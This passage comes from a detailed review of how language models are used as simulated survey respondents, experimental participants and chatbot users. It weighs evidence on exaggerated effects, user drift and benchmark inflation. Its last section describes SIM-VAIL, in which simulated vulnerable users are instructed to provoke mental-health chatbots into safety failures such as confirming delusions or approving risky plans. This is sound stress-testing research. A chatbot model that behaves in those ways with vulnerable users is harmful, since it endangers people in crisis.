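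However, predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still be too large. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is three times the true effect. GPT-4's predictions overestimated the effects on average, so they are better evidence about which of several messages works best than about how well any of them works.

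Digital twins have also scored well. Park and colleagues asked people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because a twin can't be expected to match a person who changes their own answers. They then calculated

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matched / share of answers the person repeated.

On the General Social Survey, an American survey, the result was 85%. Toubia and colleagues' twins reached 88% on experiments in behavioural economics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a raw accuracy of 72% for those twins, which implies that people repeated about 82% of their own answers. Even raw accuracy can overstate how well a twin predicts an individual's answers. If 65% of people choose the same option, a program that gives everyone that answer will be right 65% of the time without using any information about them.

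Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants and whole experiments left out of its training, and argued that it could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. That claim is very broad, given that a model's answers can depend on exact wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and collected new ratings from people and models. The models' ratings matched people's significantly less closely than they had for the original scenarios, though the size of the drop varied between models.

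### Exaggerated effects and flattened groups

Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published experiments in psychology and management with language models. According to Hullman and colleagues, the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a significant simulated result is almost no evidence of an effect in people, since it is about as likely when people show no effect as when they show one. This comparison may be too harsh, because the two maximums may come from different models and some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

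The models did worse on interaction effects, in which a treatment works differently under different conditions or for different people. Hoq and Weninger report that the models reproduced 46% to 63% of these. When a study dealt with a sensitive topic such as race or gender, the replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42%. Both weaknesses matter for AI safety research, where many questions are about sensitive topics and many are about who is most at risk.

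Simulated answers also tend to vary too little. In one of several comparisons that Hullman and colleagues cite, Bisbee and colleagues found that a model's answers about social and political groups had plausible averages but too small a spread. A simulation with too little spread can leave out the people a safety study most needs to find. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5. About 2.3% of people would score above 20. If the simulation has the same average but a standard deviation of 2.5, only about 0.003% of simulated people would.

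A simulation that exaggerates effects and understates the spread of scores is a poor guide to how many people a trial needs. A trial with two equal groups needs roughly 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. If a chatbot lowers distress by 2 points and scores have a standard deviation of 5, then d is 0.4 and each group needs 100 people. A simulation with an effect of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2.5 would give a d of 1.2 and suggest 11 people per group, far too few to detect the real effect reliably.

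Models can also misrepresent groups in ways that outsiders wouldn't notice. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked models to answer as members of various demographic groups, including questions about what it is like to have a particular identity. Hullman and colleagues report that the answers tended to resemble what outsiders expect members of a group to say more than what members say themselves. A simulated pensioner might therefore give a younger person's idea of how pensioners feel about chatbots, and a young researcher might find it convincing. Models are also less consistent when a persona holds a view that is unusual for its group, such as a conservative who favours immigration.

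The problem can be worse outside the countries that dominate the training data. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's survey answers with those of people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The answers were reasonably similar on average in all three countries, but the correlations tended to be weaker in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The simulated participants were more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones in every country, but this bias was smaller outside the United States.

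### Newer comparisons

These problems persist in newer models. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison of simulated surveys with its own high-quality polls. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the simulations estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the same project, Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. A company that used simulated respondents to decide which groups needed extra protection could see large differences where there were only small ones.

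Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that accuracy depended on how familiar the question was. Their digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. The three work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, so they have an interest in this result. It is still plausible, because a model can learn from the answers to familiar questions that pollsters have published for years, while few people have been asked about a chatbot that hasn't been released.

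Hoq and Weninger found more encouraging results for at least one model. They recruited 522 Prolific members to rate political headlines and showed some participants labels with an AI system's assessment of each headline's accuracy. They ran the same analysis on the human ratings and on simulated ratings from three models.

| Source of the ratings | How much higher people rated headlines from their own side than from the other side, in points | Share of variation due to the labels |
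|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | About 0 | 16.8% |

The labels raised ratings in every row, so any of the models would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect. Only GPT-5.2 came close to the human figures on both measures. The other two are much smaller, so a researcher can't assume that a simulation validated with one model will work with a cheaper one. The team also couldn't have known which model to trust without the 522 people.

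### Two conditions for replacing people

Even a model that predicts human answers well can give the wrong result. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions, from work by Ludwig and colleagues, that together would make it safe to substitute a model's answers for human ones.

Checking a simulation against past surveys can overstate its accuracy if there is leakage, meaning that the model's training data included information about those surveys. Suppose a company checks its simulation against 20 published surveys about chatbots, and the model was trained on articles about them. The simulation will do better on those surveys than on the company's new question. Researchers seldom know whether this has happened, because the developers of the largest models don't usually publish their training data. Researchers can instead use a model whose training data is documented, or restrict the study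 to material that appeared after the model's training ended.

Manning and Horton offer a way to avoid this problem when the set of scenarios is fixed. If the company has 200 possible warning labels, it can choose 40 at random and test them on people. It then uses 20 of those to find the best prompt and the other 20 to measure how accurately that prompt predicts people's answers. Because the company chose the labels at random, the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for all 200 even if the model had memorised some of them, but it doesn't apply to labels outside the set.

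The second condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity being estimated unchanged. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more frequent AI users trust a chatbot than infrequent users do. Let Z be 1 for frequent users and 0 for the others, and let ε be the model's error, the simulated answer minus the human one. A regression, which here just compares the two averages, gives

simulated difference = true difference + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z).

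The last term measures whether the errors are correlated with group membership. With two groups, it equals the average error among frequent users minus the average error among infrequent users.

Suppose frequent users rate their trust in the chatbot at 6 out of 10 and infrequent users rate theirs at 5. If the language model overstates the first rating and understates the second, each by only half a point, it will estimate 6.5 and 4.5. The estimated difference is then 2 points, twice the true difference, even though the errors average zero if the groups are the same size. An error of half a point in the same direction for everyone would not have changed the difference.

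Egami and colleagues used a computer simulation to measure how much errors in a model's labels can distort a statistical analysis. The model's labels were right 90% of the time. When the researchers used them in a regression as if they were human labels, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time instead of 95%.

When the estimate is biased, adding silicon subjects makes its confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. If the bias is 2.2 times the standard error, a 95% interval contains the true value about 40% of the time. Quadrupling the number of subjects halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias becomes 4.4 standard errors and the interval contains the true value less than 1% of the time. A researcher who simulates 100,000 people because they cost almost nothing will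 therefore get a very narrow interval centered on an incorrect value.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

In an experiment, the two groups are the people who got the treatment and those who didn't, and the same formula applies. Suppose a warning label lowers trust from 60 to 55 points out of 100. If a model answers 57 with or without the label, it is off by only 2 or 3 points, but its answers show no effect. Another model that answers 70 without the label and 65 with it is off by 10 points both times, yet its answers show the correct 5-point drop.

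Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often such a mismatch occurs. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and environmental action. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100 on average, about as much as those of two simple statistical models fitted to human data. The language models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the statistical models' estimates.

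Prompts that made a model's answers more realistic could also make its estimates of a message's effect less accurate. Li and Ji tried to improve the prompts using only data from people who had seen no message, since a researcher replacing a trial would not have results from treated people. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included examples of how similar people had responded, but this prompt increased the error in the estimated effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt based on a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but its answers were not consistently more realistic, so a researcher with no results from treated people would have had no good reason to pick it.

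The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among real people, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in one model's simulated data, depending on the prompt. The models seem to have generated answers as if people act on their beliefs. This is a serious weakness for studies of reliance on AI, because people can say they distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice.

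Li and Ji used small models that are no longer current, so newer ones may make smaller errors. Their results also held up only loosely in two further experiments, where realism and accuracy again had no consistent relationship. Even with a better model, researchers would still need to check effects separately, because a model can give accurate answers without accurately reproducing an experiment's effects.

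### How a treatment can change the simulated person

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, ICML 2026) identifies one way that errors can depend on the treatment. In a real trial, every participant has a history before the study begins, and random assignment spreads those histories evenly across the groups. A simulated participant starts with only a persona, and the model fills in the rest as it writes its answer. Because the treatment is already in the prompt by then, it can influence what the model fills in.

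Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches, one of which talks about exercise in technical terms. A model playing a 30-year-old man may write like a serious athlete when it talks to that coach and like a less active man when it talks to the other. Lin and colleagues call this change user drift, and it happens because models learn from text about ordinary life, where athletes are more likely than other people to have technical conversations about training. If the less active man is happier with his coach, the coach may be better, or the man may be easier to please.

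If L is the persona, a the treatment and x a type of person who fits the persona, the average simulated answer is

average under a = Σ (average answer of type x under a) × P(x | a, L).

In a randomized trial, the last factor would be P(x | L), the share of each type among people who fit the persona, which is the same in every group. In the simulation, that factor depends on the treatment, so the comparison is closer to an observational study in which different kinds of people chose different treatments, even though the researcher gave both groups identical personas.

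Drift could make a safe chatbot look harmful. Suppose version A of a support chatbot lists crisis helplines in its first reply, version B doesn't, and the two have the same effect on real users. The model simulates a severely distressed user 50% of the time with version A, but only 20% of the time with version B. If severely distressed users finish with a distress score of 7 and others with 3, the average is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5 for version A and 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.8 for version B. The company might then drop the helpline numbers, even though they don't make real users more distressed.

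### Testing for drift with negative controls

Researchers can detect drift with a negative control outcome, a question whose answer depends on the kind of person responding but can't be affected by the treatment. For example, a chatbot's first reply can't change whether a user has been in hospital for depression before. If 50% of the simulated users of version A say they have, but only 20% of those of version B do, the model has simulated different kinds of people for the two versions. The user's current distress would be a poor control because the chatbot might actually change it.

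Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | treatment 1, L) − P(z | treatment 0, L)|,

where z runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the hospital example it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Small samples give a positive distance even without drift. With 30 runs of each version and a question that splits the answers evenly, it would average about 0.1 by chance. Running the same version twice shows how large a distance to expect from chance alone.

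Lin and colleagues ran this test on six models. In one experiment, simulated participants read a leading statement before a political survey question, and the negative controls included their race, citizenship and party. In two others, participants asked an assistant to recommend a book or a film, and the assistant either praised or criticised that book or film. One control question was whether they had heard of it. Answers to the control questions shifted substantially in most cases, although the two weakest models showed very little drift in the film experiment. Weaker models may be less likely to infer a whole person from a few clues.

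In Doudkin and colleagues' persuasion study, the question about current plastic use was an unintended negative control. The answers to it should have stayed the same, but the simulated answers changed. Drift may explain this, or the models may have been giving whatever answers sounded persuaded. In either case, the simulated effect on people's intentions could not be trusted.

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues asked the silicon subjects under both treatments for a further detail, such as their religion, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the persona for both treatments before starting again. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models. Adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome usually reduced it, though not for every model. The estimated effects changed over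 the first few rounds and then settled.

A steady estimate and stable negative controls do not prove that a simulation is valid, because the model may be varying a trait that nobody asked about. In the book experiment, some models' answers to demographic questions barely changed while the estimated effect kept changing. Researchers should choose controls closely related to the outcome, such as past depression in a study of distress, and treat a large shift in those controls as a reason to reject the simulation.

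### Piloting, choosing designs and forecasting

Simulations are easiest to defend when nobody relies on the answers being right. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated respondents to find faults in a questionnaire before any person sees it. One draft survey asked how often people had seen AI-made content in the past 30 days. A persona who knew little about AI answered "rarely", reasoning that it would not recognise such content, while one who knew more answered "often", reasoning that it would. The question confused how much AI content people see with how much they can spot. The researcher can confirm this fault by rereading the question, so the personas don't need to resemble real people.

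Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, and its criticisms often matched problems they had otherwise discovered only through interviews or pilot studies with people. Simulated participants can also help test whether a study's procedure works. The software in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) turns a published study into a program and runs it from the first instruction to the final analysis. This can reveal a missing instruction or a faulty calculation before the team pays any participants.

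A simulation must be more reliable when it is used to choose among designs, because a bad ranking can discard the best option. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that simulated rankings of short messages are often informative even when the predicted effects are too large. A company with 20 possible warning labels could test the five highest-ranked labels on people, along with three picked at random from the rest. If the three do as well as the five, the ranking didn't help, and the company has only had to test three extra labels to find out.

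A simulation can also serve as a forecast. Before the human trial, the team writes down the predicted effect, preferably alongside an expert's guess, and then compares both with the result. After a dozen trials on similar questions, the team will know how often its simulations predict the direction of an effect correctly and how much they exaggerate its size. If it has human answers to some of the same questions, it can also correct the simulated estimates statistically. A first trial on people in crisis has no such record, so a forecast of no harm shouldn't be a reason to recruit fewer people or monitor them less closely.

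## Using simulated users to test how an assistant performs

Developers use simulated users to test whether an assistant will ask for a missing detail or recover from a misunderstanding, which they can't test with a fixed list of questions. But each message from a simulated user affects the assistant's reply and then the simulated user's next message, so small departures from human behaviour can build up over a conversation.

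### How the test works

τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test of customer-service assistants, follows the usual pattern:

1. A language model, the simulator, gets a goal that the assistant can't see. For example, it may have to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and do without the exchange if the shop has none in stock.
2. The simulator writes the customer's first message. The assistant replies, looks up orders in a database and follows the shop's rules.
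3. The two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation.
4. A program checks whether the assistant left the database in the correct final state and gave the customer the required information. The assistant passes only if it did both.

An assistant's success rate depends partly on the model that simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an assistant could mistake a 9-point difference like this for an improvement in the assistant.

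### People and simulated patients using the same chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom on Prolific and gave each one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

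Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with simulated patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
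|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A company that had tested the models only on their own, or only with simulated patients, would have expected the chatbots to help.

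Part of the problem was that people didn't tell the models enough. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, although the models nearly always found one when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

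People also left some of the models' useful information out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People named an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, barely better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

The simulated patients showed little of this variation. GPT-4o played all of them, with instructions to use lay language, act as if it had no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. It held ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30, its ten choices of care were either all right or all wrong. People chose correctly 43% of the time overall. If ten people each had an independent 43% chance of choosing correctly, they would all be right or all be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Ten runs of the same simulated patient therefore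 provide an amount of evidence much closer to that from one patient than from ten.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average at choosing the level of care. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated patients' scores and people's scores.

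The gap between the models and the people may be partly due to the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any of the conditions listed was relevant. If the models listed more conditions than people did, they would have had a better chance of a match. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better than people with chatbots. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would help with the missing symptoms. It's less clear that they would help people recognise the right suggestion.

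### How simulated customers differ from real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a broader comparison. They had 451 Prolific members play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover retail and airlines, and then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The assistant was always GPT-5.2. They combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

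- communication style, such as politeness and message length
- how much information the user gives, and how early
- how often the user expresses doubt or asks questions
- signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach
- how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings
- how closely the assistant's success rates match those with people

For each behaviour in the first four scores, if M is the simulator's figure and H the human one, the similarity is

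100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity on politeness is about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7.

When GPT-4o simulated users, only 1% of its messages were three words or fewer, compared with 29% of real people's. One person returning an air purifier gave details only when the assistant asked and took eight turns, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three. When the assistant opened the wrong flight reservation, one person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested that the assistant go ahead with another change.

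Such cooperative customers make the assistant's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following the task's instructions, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

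The overall index can also be a poor guide to which simulator suits a particular study. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but it reproduced the assistant's success rates with human users about as well as any other simulator did. A researcher who wants to estimate those rates might do better with GPT-4o than with a simulator that writes more like a person.

The test's final score can also be wrong. People judged that the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as passes. Asking a model to rate the conversation doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's resemblance to a human agent more than a point higher than people did on a three-point scale.

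Some of what matters to users may not appear in the transcript. For *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google had 897 paid contractors shop for clothes with a chatbot and then rate their satisfaction with each turn. A model's ratings correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own (0.17), as did those of human observers (0.16). The model's ratings correlated much more strongly with the observers' (0.58). Checking a model's ratings against those of outside observers, as many studies do, therefore can't show that the ratings reflect how users felt.

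### Calibration error

A simulator can get the average success rate right while being wrong about most tasks. Calibration error measures this by comparing success rates at each level of task difficulty:

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated users|,

where w is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. The assistant succeeds with simulated users on 90%, 60% and 20% of them, and with people on 75%, 45% and 35%. The simulated average is only 5 points too high, but the calibration error is 15 points, because the mistake on hard tasks goes in the opposite direction and partly cancels the others in the average.

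Even a perfect simulator would have some calibration error in practice, because random differences in either direction add to it. Zhou and colleagues found an error of 8.1 points between groups of people who did the same tasks. Researchers should report a figure like this alongside the simulator's error.

### Reconciling general inflation with mixed errors

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators usually make an assistant look too good. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions when they gave 18 retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

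Part of the difference comes from how they sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six levels of success, from 0% to 100%, which set the simulated average at 50%. With American users the average was 45.2%, so overall the simulation made the assistant look somewhat too good here as well.

Sorting tasks by simulated success rate also guarantees some underestimates, because people can't do worse than 0%. Luck matters too, since a task that would succeed 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. If every success rate from 0% to 100% were equally common, tasks that failed all five simulated runs would have an average true success rate of about 14%. People succeeded on 30.8% of them, so luck could account for nearly half of the apparent underestimate. It can't explain much of the overestimate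 at the 60% level, where the same calculation gives 57% and people succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Each level had only three tasks, so neither human success rate is precise.

The remaining inflation depends heavily on who the people are:

| Participants | Success with people | Simulated average minus human average | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 points | 11.7 points |
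| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 points | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 points | 17.6 points |

Simulated users did not overstate the assistant's success rate on average for speakers of Standard American English, but for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the real rate was more than 10 points lower than the simulated one. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

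No single change to the prompt fixed this. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

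Simulations can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the customer had misunderstood something or skipped part of the task. A developer who read only simulated failures would see few of these misunderstandings, which a clearer assistant might have prevented.

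### Attempts to build better simulators

Telling a model to behave more like a person can make it a worse simulator. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 points to 29.

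*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of exaggeration, which varied greatly between models. Without such instructions, the simulators matched real users' style only 6% to 8% of the time. The paper's alternative, also called *RealUserSim*, bases its simulated users on 7,275 behavioural profiles taken from more than 14,000 real chatbot conversations.

The Google team tested whether real data helps a simulator react to an assistant not covered by that data. They sent a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad chatbot, which misread keywords and went off on tangents, and people reported more than twice as much frustration with it as with the good one. One simulator had only written instructions, another also saw examples of similar human conversations, and a third was fine-tuned on such conversations. For this test, the human data for the last two came only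 from conversations with the good chatbot. With the bad one, they still showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, much as people had. The simulator with only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman's (2026) summary of the work.

None of the three simulators wrote convincingly like a person. A program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was 99% accurate, and a much simpler one that used only words and pairs of words was 92% accurate. Small habits of style are enough to identify a simulator, so this result doesn't show that a simulator reacts wrongly, and Meshi and colleagues were right to test reactions separately.

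Researchers can also test a simulator by whether it helps produce a better assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators. AI judges scored each practice conversation, and the training adjusted the assistant to earn higher scores. The researchers then had 283 Prolific members work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

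The assistant trained with a role-playing model as its simulated user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no detectable gain. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real chats won 58% of comparisons with the original and 57% with the first assistant. On a separate benchmark, a larger simulator produced a better assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned.

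A test with the role-playing simulator would not have shown the difference between the two trained assistants, since both scored about 89 out of 100 with it. With a second fine-tuned simulator that was not used to train either assistant, the role-play-trained assistant scored 73 and the other scored 83. Developers should therefore test an assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. Suh and colleagues' tests with people covered only writing tasks, and on the benchmark they found no clear difference for mathematics or programming.

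Simulators are improving quickly by these measures. *MIMESIS* (2026), a model trained to simulate users, scored 94.0 on RealUserSim's fidelity index, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the next best model. But GPT-4o's results in Zhou and colleagues' study suggest that a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee accurate success rates.

### When simulated users predicted human results

The most favourable validation so far concerns AI interviewers, chatbots that question people for research. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five interviewers on three topics, with 30 people for each combination (450 in all), then repeated the 15 studies with simulated interviewees.

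Each simulated interviewee has a short persona, 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, such as memory and willingness to disclose sensitive things. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five memories that best match it, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model writes the answer from them. So, unlike many simulated customers, the simulated interviewee can't tell the interviewer everything at once.

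Across 12 measures, the simulated and human results had an average correlation of 0.86. Replacing the large model behind the simulated interviewees with a small one lowered the average only slightly, to 0.83. The correlations were weakest for how comfortable people felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience (0.67). People who felt uncomfortable often didn't say so during the interview but complained in the survey afterwards. Simulated interviewees tended to say outright that they didn't want to discuss something, which made the interviewer move on.

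These results are good evidence for comparing interviewers, with some limits. Several of the measures, such as the number of leading questions, describe the interviewer and may depend little on who is answering. The same AI judge scored most measures in both the human and simulated interviews, so its biases could raise the correlation. The researchers set the interviewees' traits using surveys from the human studies, which a team starting on a new topic wouldn't have. Two of the researchers work for Listen Labs, which sells AI-led interviews.

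The difference in tasks may also explain why this simulation worked better than the one with patients. An interviewee mostly has to answer questions, while Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide what to mention and which suggestion to believe. Simulated users may be more reliable when the assistant leads the conversation, but nobody has tested this directly.

### The human comparison groups are stand-ins too

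Most of the people in these comparisons were crowdworkers playing assigned roles. Bean and colleagues' participants did not really have headaches, and Zhou and colleagues' customers would not really get refunds. Someone with real stomach pain knows where it hurts without reading a scenario, but may be too frightened to describe it well. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than Bean and colleagues' participants.

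Quality checks can make the human group less realistic. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge how well each participant played the role and answered the survey, and kept only the conversations that passed. When they tested this judge on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including six that a researcher had found acceptable. Real customers include confused and careless people, so if the filter removed many participants like that, simulators may be even further from real customers than the index suggests.

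Some of the studies came closer to real use. Suh and colleagues let people choose a writing topic they knew something about, and Ivey and colleagues interviewed people about their own lives. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) avoids role-play by comparing six simulators with 351 sessions from real users. To measure satisfaction, however, it uses an AI judge's scores for about 1,000 other real sessions per assistant. Such scores can be unreliable, as the clothes shoppers' own ratings show.

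### A procedure for validating a simulated test

1. Run the full test with at least three simulators from different developers, including one trained on real conversations if possible. Use many personas instead of many runs of a few, and keep the assistant and the scoring fixed. Report the range of results. When comparing two assistants, include a question that can reveal user drift.

2. Have people do a random subset of the tasks from each subject and level of difficulty. This should include tasks that every simulator passed, because those may hide failures that only people trigger. Use separate runs to set the difficulty levels, so that luck in the sorting doesn't look like an error in the simulation.

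3. Recruit people from the groups that will use the assistant, and let them pursue goals of their own where this is safe. Keep conversations with confused or impatient participants.

4. For each group, report both the difference in average success and the calibration error. Compare two halves of the human sample with each other to see how much error would arise by chance.

5. Read a sample of failures from people and from each simulator, and record whether the assistant, the user or the scoring was at fault.

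6. Decide separately which claims survive. Suppose assistant A succeeds in about 80% of simulated conversations and assistant B in 70%, and A leads with every simulator. In 200 human conversations with each, A succeeds in 66% and B in 58%. The claim that A succeeds 80% of the time doesn't survive, and the team should report 66%, give or take 7 points. The claim that A is better has some support, but the human difference of 8 points has a margin of error of almost 10, so the team should call it likely and not established.

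Suppose also that 50 of each assistant's conversations were with speakers of one dialect, and that A succeeded in 52% of these and B in 56%. The margin of error is now about 20 points, so the team can't say which assistant is better for these speakers without recruiting more of them. But if a simulated customer got A to cancel the wrong order, and a real customer could have sent the same messages, that failure is possible whatever the averages are.

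## Using simulated users to look for dangerous behaviour

Simulated users don't have to match real people as closely when researchers are looking for dangerous failures as when they are estimating success rates, because one plausible conversation is enough to show that a failure is possible. Researchers also have few other ways to search. They can't assign people in a suicidal crisis to an untested chatbot, and a failure that occurs once in 500 conversations takes thousands of conversations to study. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with their simulated teenagers. At 20 minutes each, that many conversations with real teenagers would have taken more than 10,000 hours.

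In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the users in their test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, because a fixed script can't react to what the chatbot writes. People pretending to be suicidal could react, but they are expensive, and asking them to do it raises ethical questions.

### A simulated user with instructions to provoke failures

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test that uses simulated users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user wants the chatbot to do one of six things, which are to confirm a belief, offer reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms, approve a risky plan or glorify an extreme state of mind. Claude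 Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

Besides playing its profile, the simulated user had to plan messages likely to trigger a safety failure, and it could end the conversation once it found one. Its instructions ruled out asking directly for ways to self-harm, so any failure had to come from how the chatbot handled a less obvious request.

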